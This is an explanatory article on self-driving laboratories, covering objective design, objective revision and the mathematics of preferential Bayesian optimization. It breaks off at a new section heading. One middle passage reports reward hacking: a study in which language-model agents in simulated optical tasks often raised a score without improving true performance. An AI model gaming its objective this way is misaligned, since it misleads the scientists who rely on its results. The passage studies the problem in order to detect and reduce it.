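# Human preference elicitation and mid-campaign objective revision in self-driving laboratories

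## Self-driving laboratories and the score they optimise

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that chooses each experiment based on the results so far. Scientists use these laboratories when there are far too many possible recipes, geometries or process conditions to try them all; *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions applications from catalysts to protein engineering. A campaign is a connected series of experiments directed at one stated goal, and it runs as a loop. The algorithm picks a design, meaning the settings of one experiment. Machines make the sample and measure it. The measurement updates a model of how settings affect results, and the algorithm uses that model to pick the next design. The loop ends when results stop improving, when they reach a target the team set beforehand, or when the allotted experiments run out.

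The hardware depends on what the laboratory studies. At Boston University, the system in *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (2023) has five 3D printers, a scale, a machine that tests the printed parts' mechanical behaviour, and a robot arm that carries the parts between stations. In Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix and bake powders through the night and an X-ray instrument scans the products. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that when a rack jams, an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who tries to fix the fault from bed. The PoLARIS platform makes light-emitting nanomaterials in small flowing droplets, and according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make the materials brighter.

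### How the algorithm picks the next experiment

Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good designs when every trial takes a lot of time or money. A surrogate model predicts the scores of untried designs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then uses the predictions and uncertainties to choose the next experiment.

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs give similar scores. Its uncertainty is low near tested designs and grows with distance from them, as its predictions return towards a baseline.

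An invented example shows how the two parts work. A team wants the highest yield from a reaction and can vary only the temperature. Three runs gave yields of 30% at 40 °C, 62% at 60 °C and 55% at 80 °C. From these results, the surrogate model makes the following predictions for three untried temperatures, in percentage points of yield.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Prediction plus twice the uncertainty | Expected improvement on 62 |
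|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 47 | 5 | 57 | 0.0 |
| 65 °C | 64 | 3 | 70 | 2.5 |
| 100 °C | 50 | 12 | 74 | 1.0 |

The model predicts the best result at 65 °C. Doing the next run there would be exploiting, which means working where results already look good. Exploring would mean trying 100 °C, where the model has very little data and the result might be much better.

Acquisition functions differ in how they weigh the prediction against its uncertainty. The upper confidence bound, which Snapp and Brown (2023) explain in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, is $\mu(x) + \lambda\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the predicted score of design $x$, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\lambda$ is a number that the team sets. (Snapp and Brown use $\sigma^2$, but $\sigma$ keeps both terms in the same unit.) With $\lambda = 0$ the rule selects 65 °C. With $\lambda = 2$ it selects 100 °C, where the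 bound is 74 compared with 70 at 65 °C, even though the predicted yield at 100 °C is 12 points below the best result so far. The choice changes at a $\lambda$ of about 1.6.

Expected improvement, a common alternative, is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far, with any shortfall counting as zero: $\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(x) - y_{\text{best}})]$. Here it favours 65 °C, so the same three data points can lead to different fourth experiments depending on which rule a person picked.

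Suppose the team chooses $\lambda = 2$ and the run at 100 °C yields 41%. The model lowers its predictions and uncertainty at high temperatures, so the next run moves back to near 65 °C.

Real campaigns adjust more variables. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes a carbon nanotube campaign that varied two gas pressures, the amount of water vapour and the temperature, and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments. Snapp and Brown base their advice on a Boston campaign of more than 25,000 experiments over two years.

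### Design, outcome and objective

The example left out a step, because instruments don't measure yield directly. An instrument records something like how much light a solution absorbs, and a calculation converts that reading into a percentage. The design is what the laboratory sets. The outcome is what the instruments record for that design, before any scoring. The objective is the rule that turns outcomes into the score the algorithm maximises. In the nanotube campaign, the design was the four growth settings, the outcome was a set of Raman spectra (measurements of how the growing tubes scatter laser light), and the objective was a growth rate calculated from those spectra.

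That conversion can discard a lot of information, as when a microscope image is reduced to a single roughness value or an X-ray pattern to a purity. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) point out in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* that people write the analysis scripts before the experiments begin, and that the algorithm then learns only from the resulting number. If the campaign reaches conditions where the samples behave in a way the script's writers did not anticipate, the script still returns a number, and the surrogate model treats it like any other.

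Writing the objective involves choices that data cannot determine. For a material meant to emit light at a particular wavelength, Wakabayashi and Otsuka give two standard scores, the negative distance from the target, $-|q - q_{\text{target}}|$, and the negative squared distance. A miss of 10 nanometres is penalised twice as heavily as a miss of 5 under the first score and four times as heavily under the second. Both scores are highest at the target, but the difference matters because the model learns mostly from misses.

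Scoring is harder when several properties matter at once. A structural material has strength, stiffness, density, cost and toughness, and Snapp and Brown note that the team must combine these into one value before the algorithm can select anything. One way is to weight them. The people who want the material should decide how much extra cost a unit of toughness is worth, because that depends on what the material is for.

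People therefore still choose the objective, even in the newest systems, where everything after that can run unattended. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) presents an AI agent that turns a stated objective into a complete optimization campaign, and its evaluation included two live experimental platforms, but someone still has to state the objective. PoLARIS selected its own recipes after scientists had chosen the starting materials and the property to improve. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say that defining the score sometimes matters more than the choice of algorithm, since Bayesian optimization can only optimise the quantity it is given.

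### Two ways for a written score to fail

Some qualities of a 3D print, such as surface finish and the clarity of fine detail, are easy to judge by eye but hard to measure. Printing laboratories still tune them largely by trial and error, according to Deneault, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Preferential Bayesian optimization improves the efficiency of printing objects with subjective qualities*. Cameras and other sensors work well when the objective is easy to quantify, but Deneault and colleagues think that sensors alone are likely to be inadequate for texture, shape or overall look.

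Goals other than appearance can also be hard to score. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) had this problem when setting up a robot, and remark in *How to Capture Human Preference* that a single-number objective is often difficult to define. Biswas and colleagues see it in microscopy, where researchers early in a project often spot a promising direction by noticing that one spectrum looks odd next to another. Such oddities can't be scripted in advance because nobody has seen them yet.

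A team in this position at least tends to know it lacks a good score, but it may be tempted to write a stand-in anyway. For instance, a smoothness score computed from photographs would go up when the part is smooth, but it might also go up when the camera is out of focus.

That is already the other kind of failure, in which the score rises but the quality does not. Suppose the product of the same reaction is orange and the laboratory estimates yield from how much light the solution absorbs. At 100 °C the mixture chars. The brown tar absorbs nearly all the light, the detector reaches the top of its range, and the script converts that reading into a yield of 97%, although the flask holds almost no product. In the earlier version, this run scored 41 and sent the search back towards 65 °C. Now the surrogate model predicts high yields all around 100 °C, and the loop may spend its next dozen experiments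 making tar. The algorithm is working correctly, and anyone who watches only the score will think the campaign is going well.

A loophole is a way to score well on the objective without having the quality the scientists wanted. AI researchers call exploiting loopholes reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples, most of them from software agents, and argues that the problem can arise in any system that maximises an objective. It advises scientists to expect loopholes in most objectives and to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

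*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the score rises without a real improvement in three simulated optical tasks. Language models chose each action, such as changing a projected pattern or a reconstruction step. In some runs they were given only a performance score. In others they were also given diagnostics, each of which measured how far the experiment departed from some physical condition, for example how much light fell outside the intended region. The team later computed the true physical performance using a reference hidden from the models, and counted the decisions after which the score had risen by more than its normal scatter but the true performance had not improved. These made up 23.6 to 39.0% of decisions with the score alone and 0.9 to 1.9% with the diagnostics.

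It would be a mistake to apply those percentages to a chemistry campaign, because they come from language models acting in simulations, not from Bayesian optimization at a bench, and they count decisions that left the true performance flat as well as those that made it worse. The comparison does establish the role of the feedback, since the available actions and budgets were the same in both conditions and the analysis covered 7,486 decisions. The diagnostics are also limited because someone had to list the physical conditions beforehand, and a check for stray light does not help with a fault that is not on the list.

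Infeasible proposals are a more common problem in these laboratories than bad objectives. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) puts them first, citing mixtures that separate, gels that set too early and nozzles that clog. Drifting instruments and ageing reagents make matters worse. But a clogged nozzle stops the run and prompts someone to check, whereas a loophole in the objective is easier to miss because the score rises as everyone hoped.

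### Learning the score, or rewriting it

One remedy is to learn the score from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. In the printing campaigns of Deneault and colleagues, the system printed three objects, photographed them and sent the pictures to the phone of a team member, the judge, who ranked them. The algorithm then inferred a score from the rankings. This method, called preferential Bayesian optimization, learns from comparisons between candidates instead of measured scores. It suits the first kind of failure, where people recognise the quality but cannot write it down. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to an extruder whose operators compared each new sample with the one before.

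The other remedy, objective revision, keeps the written score but lets the team change it once results show that it rewards the wrong thing. In the tar example, the team might throw out readings at the detector's ceiling or add a penalty for brown. Wakabayashi and Otsuka observe that conventional Bayesian optimization assumes a fixed objective throughout the campaign, whereas in actual research an unexpected observation may well call for a new one. Snapp and Brown treat such changes as a normal part of operation. They list six settings that a human operator should keep reviewing during the campaign, including the performance metric and more technical ones such as the range of designs and the acquisition function.

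Both remedies make the final numbers harder to interpret. Unlike a percentage yield, which means the same thing in any laboratory, a score inferred from rankings has no unit and depends on who did the ranking. Deneault and colleagues ran some of their vase campaigns for a judge's preference for slender vases and others for a preference for bulbous ones, so a high score in the first set doesn't show how a vase would rank in the second. Revising the objective makes scores harder to compare over time. If the team closes the tar loophole after the twentieth run, the best score on record may drop from 97 to 66 even though no experimental result has changed. The people who write the new rule will also have seen the earlier results, and could tell which designs it would favour.

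This matters for the claims that laboratories publish. Snapp and Brown cite reports that self-driving laboratories needed 10 to 600 times fewer experiments than a grid search to reach a given level of performance. Such a count depends on performance being defined the same way throughout. Other researchers also check published claims. Sisson recounts that after the A-Lab's 2023 paper announced dozens of new materials, other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

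People can influence a campaign by ranking every batch, which adjusts the search each time, or by rewriting the objective, which may happen only once in a thousand experiments but can redirect the whole campaign. Some laboratories now build human intervention into the software. At Argonne National Laboratory, an "AI advisor" monitors a self-driving laboratory called Polybot and, when performance declines, prompts the researchers to consider switching strategy or refining the range of designs. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* credits this arrangement with a polymer that performed 150% better than those from the previous leading technique, but the figure does not separate the algorithm's contribution from the researchers'.

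## How an algorithm learns a score from comparisons

A judge who prefers one printed vase to another supplies a single bit of information. Preferential Bayesian optimization learns a score from many such answers by assuming that the judge's choices follow a hidden number for each candidate, its latent utility $u$. The algorithm infers $u$ from the record of wins and losses, then runs the usual Bayesian optimization loop on the inferred values, except that it asks a person to compare the next designs.

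### From utility to the chance of winning

Before the first comparison, the Gaussian process gives every design a utility with mean 0 and the same variance. A function called the kernel sets how fast the correlation between two designs' utilities falls with the distance between them. Under the squared-exponential kernel, which Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) used in *qEUBO*, two designs a distance $d$ apart have correlation $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is a length scale that the software fits to the data. The correlation is 0.7 at a distance of 0.84 length scales and 0.4 at 1.35. Because of these correlations, one comparison also changes the predicted utilities of designs that nobody has made.

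People don't always choose the same way twice, so the model predicts probabilities. Suppose the judge's impression of a candidate equals its utility plus a random error with a normal distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge picks whichever candidate makes the better impression. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

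$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It equals one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as $a$ pulls ahead. Statisticians call this the probit form.

The main alternative is the logistic form, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, with the noise level $\lambda$ set to 1:

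$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))/\lambda}}$$

With $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ the two curves almost coincide for small differences.

| $u(a)-u(b)$ | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The probit and logistic forms diverge when the judge picks a much worse candidate. At a difference of 3, the probability of that choice is about 1 in 740 under the probit form and 1 in 150 under the logistic form. A mistaken tap on the judge's phone therefore distorts a probit model more, because the utilities have to move further to make the answer plausible.

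Both forms force a choice, even when the judge sees no difference. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* adds a third answer, "can't tell", which the judge gives when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold $\gamma$. The probability that $a$ wins becomes $\Phi\left((u(a)-u(b)-\gamma)/\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\right)$, and the software fits $\gamma$ along with the kernel. With $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, two equally good candidates would produce "can't tell" 24% of the time and a win for each 38% of the time. A "can't tell" answer is evidence that the two utilities are close, which is lost when the judge has to pick one at random. In simulations where judges gave this answer to 10 to 20% of questions, the extended model clearly outperformed methods that forced a choice.

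### One comparison, worked through

In this example, the scores of three vases, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each have prior mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. The correlations are 0.5 between $a$ and $b$, 0.7 between $a$ and $c$, and 0.4 between $b$ and $c$. The judge compares $a$ with $b$ and prefers $a$.

For a single comparison there is an exact formula for the new mean of any design $x$, which Wu and Gardner (2026) derive in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*:

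$$\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid a\succ b] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[u(x),\,u(a)-u(b)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[u(a)-u(b)]+1}}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the old mean, $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $\tau$ is the expected difference $\mu(a)-\mu(b)$ divided by the same square root. The 1 under the root is the variance of the judge's error.

The variance of $u(a)-u(b)$ is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the root is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both means are 0, so $\tau = 0$ and $\phi(0)/\Phi(0) = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798$. Dividing this by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.564, so each design's mean moves by 0.564 times its covariance with $u(a)-u(b)$.

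| Vase | Covariance with $u(a)-u(b)$ | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.28 |
| $b$ | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.28 |
| $c$ | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.17 |

The predicted utility of $c$ has risen, even though nobody has judged it, because $c$ resembles the winner, $a$, more than the loser, $b$. If $c$ had been equally correlated with both, its predicted utility would not have changed. The judge's answer also has a modest effect on the predicted utilities of $a$ and $b$. The model would give $a$ only a two-in-three chance of winning a repeat comparison, since one win could easily be an accident.

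### Why later updates need approximation

When an instrument returns a number with normal error, the updated Gaussian process is still a Gaussian process, and a short formula gives it exactly. A comparison reveals only that one noisy utility exceeded another. Multiplying the normal prior by $\Phi$ lowers the probability of utilities that make the observed answer unlikely, which skews the distribution. One factor of this kind is manageable, as the example shows, but after thirty comparisons the posterior is a normal distribution multiplied by thirty of these factors, and no simple formula gives its mean or spread.

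The oldest remedy in this field is the Laplace approximation, which Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) set out in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. The software finds the most probable set of utilities by minimising

$$S(\mathbf{u}) = -\sum_{n}\log\Phi(z_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{u}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{u}$$

where $z_n$ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in comparison $n$, divided by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances. The first term penalises utilities that make the recorded answers improbable, and the second penalises utilities that the prior makes improbable. The software then places a normal distribution at the minimum and matches its width to the curvature there. For the three vases this gives means of 0.25, −0.25 and 0.15, each closer to zero than the exact values, because the peak of a skewed distribution does not coincide with its mean.

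Variational inference instead searches among distributions of a convenient form, usually normal ones, for the one closest to the true posterior overall. Astudillo and colleagues use it, and so does *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. Sampling doesn't require fitting a normal distribution. In the example, a program could draw many triples of utilities from the prior, keep each one with probability $\Phi(u(a)-u(b))$, and average those it kept, which would be about half. After twenty unrelated comparisons in which either answer was equally likely, it would keep only about one draw in a million, so practical samplers move step by step through the region of plausible utilities. They can be very accurate, but may be slow for a judge waiting for the next question.

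In ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses measured scores, the uncertainty depends on where the team has measured and not on the results, once the model's settings are fixed. With comparisons, as Menn and colleagues stress, it also depends on the answers, which affects how useful each question is. In their formula, an answer between two candidates with equal estimated utilities gets a weight of 0.64. The weight is 0.11 if the fitted utilities put the winner ahead by 2 (in units of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$) and 0.89 if they put the winner behind by 2. A judge therefore adds very little information by confirming that good vases beat terrible ones.

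### Turning a ranking into pairs

The model takes pairwise comparisons as input, but the judge in the printing campaigns ranked three objects at a time. Deneault and colleagues explain the conversion in their *Supplement to "Preferential Bayesian Optimization Improves the Efficiency of Printing Objects with Subjective Qualities"*. A ranking of $a$ over $b$ over $c$ enters the model as three comparisons, $a \succ b$, $b \succ c$ and $a \succ c$. The third relies on transitivity, since the judge never compared $a$ and $c$ in isolation. A ranking of $q$ items gives $q(q-1)/2$ comparisons, while naming only the winner gives $q-1$.

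Converting a ranking of three vases into three pairwise comparisons is convenient, but it makes the model slightly too confident because it treats the comparisons as separate answers with independent errors. If the vases are equally good, any ranking has a probability of 1/6. The model instead assigns it 1/8, because three independent comparisons also allow circular answers, which a ranking cannot contain. For equally good options under the probit model, the three comparisons carry a third more statistical information than the ranking does.

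The logistic form extends directly to a choice of one winner among $q$ options, so the choice need not be converted into pairwise comparisons. Option $i$ wins with probability $e^{u(x_i)/\lambda}/\sum_j e^{u(x_j)/\lambda}$.

The number of options to show in each question depends partly on efficiency. Deneault and colleagues simulated campaigns of 80 questions with six or eight variables and found that three options worked better than two, but going from three to five had negligible practical benefit. Astudillo and colleagues found a large gain from two to four options and a smaller, less consistent one from four to six. The two results fit together if we count the pairwise relations each answer gives. In the printing simulation, the judge ranked all three options, which gives three relations, but picked only a winner from five, which gives four. When the judge picks only a winner, moving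 from two options to four triples the number of relations, from one to three.

### Choosing the next question

An acquisition function for comparisons has to score a pair of designs. One widely used rule is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, where the judge compares measured properties rather than designs, but the formula is the same in both cases:

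$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{E}[\max\{u(x_1),u(x_2)\}] = \mu(x_2) + \Delta\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

The second expression holds when the posterior is normal. Here $\Delta = \mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)$ is the difference between the two means, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $u(x_1)-u(x_2)$. A pair scores well if both designs look good and it is uncertain which is better.

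EUBO for the vases also depends on the spread after the first answer. In this example, each variance and covariance falls by the product of the two designs' entries in the table above, divided by $\pi$. The variance of $a$ becomes $1 - 0.25/\pi = 0.92$, that of $c$ becomes 0.97, and their covariance becomes 0.65. The difference between $a$ and $c$ then has variance $0.92 + 0.97 - 2 \times 0.65 = 0.59$ and standard deviation 0.77. If we treat the posterior as normal, EUBO for the pair is $0.17 + 0.11 \times 0.56 + 0.77 \times 0.39 \approx 0.53$.

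| Pair | Gap between means | Standard deviation of the difference | EUBO | Expected best mean after a noisy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $c$ | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.415 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| $b$, $c$ | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.333 |

The next question is therefore $a$ against $c$. The difference between $b$ and $c$ is more uncertain, but $b$ has just lost, which lowers that pair's priority.

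Lin and colleagues prove that if the judge never errs, this choice is the best possible for a team with one question left. In their proof, the team recommends one design if the first option wins and another if the second wins. Asking the judge to compare those two designs directly would do at least as well, and EUBO measures exactly what that comparison would yield. If the judge can err, the pair that EUBO selects is worth at most $0.43\,\sigma$ less than the best question would be with a perfect judge.

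The last column of the table is the knowledge gradient, which takes the errors into account. It is the expected value of the highest posterior mean after the team answers. (Strictly, the knowledge gradient is this value minus today's highest mean, 0.282, but subtracting a constant does not change the order.) If the team asks about $a$ and $c$, then $a$ wins with probability 0.536 and its mean rises to 0.440; otherwise $c$ wins and has the highest mean, 0.386. The expected value is therefore 0.415. Asking about $a$ and $b$ again would barely improve on 0.282, because even if $b$ won this time, the model's estimates for the two vases would only become about equal. The knowledge gradient ranks that question last, whereas EUBO ranks it second.

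Wu and Gardner used the update formula from the worked example to make the exact knowledge gradient practical for pairs. They report that it often beats earlier rules on benchmark problems, but also show a case where it does poorly. They describe EUBO as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when the judge is noisy, but in the worked example EUBO is 0.53 and the knowledge gradient is 0.415. EUBO is higher because it counts the better of the two utilities in full, whereas a judge who makes errors sometimes picks the other.

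**Expected improvement** works less well with comparisons. In ordinary Bayesian optimization it avoids remeasuring the best design found so far, since another measurement is unlikely to produce an improvement. With comparisons, however, that design is the natural one to compare new designs against. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which the best design's utility is already known. Expected improvement then never includes that design in a question, so the algorithm learns how the other designs compare with each other but not whether any of them is better, and the error never falls to zero. Expected improvement also stalled in their simulation with seven variables and a well-tested starting design, while EUBO kept progressing. A laboratory trying to improve a recipe it has used for years also starts from a well-tested design.

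Noisy expected improvement reduces the problem by averaging over the uncertainty in the utilities, including that of the best design so far. Deneault and colleagues used a version of it for their printing campaigns. It measures improvement from the highest point of the estimated utility function, whether or not anyone has printed that design, and selects three new designs together. In their simulations, six variants of noisy expected improvement and two of EUBO mostly performed similarly. In Astudillo and colleagues' main comparison of two-option questions, however, EUBO outperformed the other methods on five of six problems. The test conditions probably explain much of the difference. The printing simulation used a utility with a single peak and stopped at 80 questions, while Astudillo and colleagues' tests included functions with many peaks and ran to 150 questions after a random start.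 Expected improvement and EUBO tend to select similar questions early on and diverge later.

Thompson sampling chooses questions at random by drawing two complete utility functions from the posterior, finding the best design under each, and asking the judge to compare those designs. After the first answer in the example, $a$ is the best of the three vases with probability 45%, $c$ with 39% and $b$ with 17%. Two draws would put $a$ against $c$ about 34% of the time and select the same vase twice 38% of the time. With thousands of possible designs, exact repeats are rarer. The method treats both options alike, and Lazzaro and colleagues show that it needs two searches over single designs instead of one search over all pairs. A sampled comparison function always splits into one utility minus another, so the best first option is the same whatever the second option is. An upper-confidence-bound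 rule does not split this way, and its choice of first option depends on the second.

All these rules can propose two or more new samples per question, which is wasteful when making a sample takes more resources than judging it. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that EUBO can instead generate one design and pair it with either the last design or the best so far. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compared three ways of using EUBO on a simulated problem under a fixed budget. Two new designs per question worked best when only judging used much of the budget. One new design against the previous one worked best when making and judging a sample used similar amounts. When making samples used far more than judging them, comparing each new design with five old ones worked best, and two new designs per question did clearly worst. Many self-driving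 laboratories are closer to that last case, if their samples keep long enough to compare again.

### What the utility numbers mean

Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the differences between candidates, so the predicted answers stay the same. They also stay the same if every utility and $\sigma$ are doubled. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, and software has to fix both by convention. Wu and Gardner set the noise to 1, while *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* fixes both the noise and the spread of the prior.

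So a utility of 0.28 is not "65% better" than one of 0.17, and a negative utility does not mean that a vase is bad. The best of forty ugly vases will have a high utility. If a team decides in advance to stop at a utility of 2, it can't expect the result to have any particular quality. It also can't compare the final utilities of two campaigns, even with the same judge, unless some designs appear in both.

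Predicted win rates, such as the 54% for $a$ over $c$ in the example, are the same under any convention. A team that wants others to be able to check its result could report how often it expects the judge to prefer the new design to a fixed reference, such as the product it already sells. Fresh comparisons can then show whether the figure was right.

The model learns the distances between utilities from the judge's inconsistencies and from the prior assumption that utility changes smoothly with the design. A judge who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the designs, because stretching or squeezing the utility scale without changing that order would leave every answer the same.

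### What the model takes for granted

A model that assigns each candidate a single utility cannot represent circular preferences. If $a$ usually beats $b$ and $b$ usually beats $c$, the model must predict that $a$ usually beats $c$. But a real judge might prefer $a$ to $b$ for its surface, $b$ to $c$ for its shape, and $c$ to $a$ for its colour. After one answer of each kind in the vase example, the most probable utilities are all exactly 0, as they were before the first question, but the differences between them are less uncertain. The model therefore treats a disagreement between criteria as evidence that the vases are about equally good.

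Dueling bandit algorithms, which repeatedly pick two options from a fixed list and learn which one wins, don't need a utility. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) work with a table of win probabilities and look for the Copeland winner, the option that wins more than half the time against the largest number of others. If it does so against all of them, it is also the Condorcet winner. A Copeland winner exists even when preferences are circular, but the method shares no information between similar options, so it suits a shortlist better than a continuous range of recipes. Like the utility models, it also assumes that the order in which the options appear has no effect. A laboratory can shuffle the positions in case the order does matter.

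The model also assumes that the judge's taste stays the same, so the likelihood weights early and late answers equally. If a judge starts out liking slender vases and ends up liking bulbous ones, the fitted utility averages the two tastes, and the algorithm may recommend a vase that the judge would not have chosen at either point.

Finally, the model uses one noise level for all questions. Under the probit form, errors are common between near-equal candidates and almost absent between very different ones, but the noise doesn't increase when judges are tired or when a pair is hard to compare because the candidates differ in several ways at once. Lin and colleagues tested a different error pattern, simulating judges who picked the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap between the two. EUBO still did well, and the results were similar with probit errors. This suggests that EUBO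 can tolerate occasional careless answers, but the simulations didn't cover a judge whose errors are all biased in the same direction.

### Where the method came from, and what it guarantees

The probability models are much older than their use in optimization. The probit form dates to Thurstone in 1927 and the logistic form to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In 2005 Chu and Ghahramani combined the probit form with a Gaussian process prior and the Laplace approximation, and most later methods build on that model. Brochu and colleagues used comparisons to drive a search, notably in a 2010 system for designing animations in which a user picked the better of two images. According to Astudillo and colleagues, one option was the design with the highest estimated utility among those already shown, and the other was the design with the greatest expected improvement over that design.

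The name comes from *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which set the goal of finding the Condorcet winner. The paper proposed pure exploration, a form of expected improvement, and a form of Thompson sampling as ways to select the next duel. The last two rely on a score for how often a design beats the rest of the design space, and that score takes too much computation with more than a few variables.

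For years these rules had little theory behind them. Researchers usually state guarantees in terms of regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best design. Lazzaro and colleagues measure it in win probabilities. If the best design would beat the two options in a question 70% and 60% of the time, that question adds $(0.7 + 0.6 - 1)/2 = 0.15$ to the regret. A useful guarantee shows that the total grows more slowly than the number of questions $T$, so the average regret per question tends to zero.

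Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, presented their bound on total regret as the first of its kind for this problem. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved a tighter one in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, for a method that selects questions in batches. In April 2026 Lazzaro and colleagues proved a bound for Thompson sampling that selects one question at a time. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ questions is at most of order

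$$\beta_T\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)}$$

Here $\Gamma(T)$ measures the most that can be learned about the utility function from $T$ questions, and $\beta_T$, the width of the confidence band, grows roughly as $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$. The regret bound is therefore of order $\Gamma(T)\sqrt{T}$, the same as for Thompson sampling with measured scores, although learning from one-bit answers can still take many more questions.

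The strength of the guarantee depends on the kernel and the number of variables. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\Gamma(T)$ grows very slowly, and the average regret tends to zero. For the rougher Matérn-5/2 kernel, which the team used in its experiments, $\Gamma(T)$ grows as $T^{d/(5+d)}$ with $d$ variables. At that rate, the Thompson sampling bound guarantees that the average regret tends to zero only with four variables or fewer, and the bound from Xu, Wang and colleagues only with one or two. The bound for the batch method of Kayal and colleagues guarantees it for any number of variables. The algorithms may still work well beyond these limits, but the theorems don't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the kernel is known and that the utility function is no rougher than a stated limit.

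The experiments with Thompson sampling are simulations too. One used recorded hydrogen yields for 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, and generated each "preference" by comparing yields with added noise. After 800 questions, the method had lower regret per question than three earlier preference methods. A method that received the actual yields did better for the same number of questions. Preferences did better only when they cost sufficiently less than measurements; the team tried cost ratios of up to 7. A laboratory could measure all 63 catalysts in far fewer than 800 runs, so the test compares algorithms but isn't a realistic plan for a campaign.

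### Many variables and several utilities

Most preference methods search the whole design space, which becomes inefficient when there are many variables. Earlier attempts to fix this mostly assumed that only a few combinations of variables matter. Menn and colleagues instead keep all the variables and search near a promising design. One of their methods keeps proposals inside a box around the current centre and adjusts the size of the box as it goes. Another selects the comparisons that best reveal the slope of the utility at the current design, then takes a step uphill. A third also estimates the curvature and searches along the resulting direction. The uncertainty left after a comparison depends on which option wins, so the slope-based method has to compute both outcomes for every possible question.

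In tests, local search did best on problems with many variables and steep, complicated utility functions, where it could greatly reduce total regret. Total regret matters in a laboratory because somebody has to make and judge every poor sample. Global methods remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer variables. But local search can settle on a nearby peak and miss a better one elsewhere, and its advantage in the tests depended on starting in a good region.

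Menn and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, the 2024 method of Xu, Wang and colleagues is the only preference method with a regret guarantee, but this overlooks the results of 2025 and April 2026. They also object that the method needs direct measurements of the score to tune its settings, and a team relying on comparisons doesn't have these measurements. This practical objection is sound, and *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* makes it too.

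A single utility may also not be enough. A person fitting an exoskeleton may care about both comfort and speed without wanting to set the trade-off in advance. *Preferential Multiobjective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) handles several latent objectives with a version of Thompson sampling that uses weights to combine them into one number when selecting a question. The paper proves that the method finds the right answer given unlimited questions, but does not show how many it needs. The method outperformed several benchmarks on four artificial functions and on simulated exoskeleton and driving tasks, where a program with a known utility answered every question.

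## Running a campaign on a scientist's judgements

In most of the tests described so far, the judge was a program with a known utility. Its answers were immediate and unaffected by fatigue. A laboratory has to find a person who knows what they want, show them samples they can assess, and keep asking for their judgements over hours or days.

### Who judges

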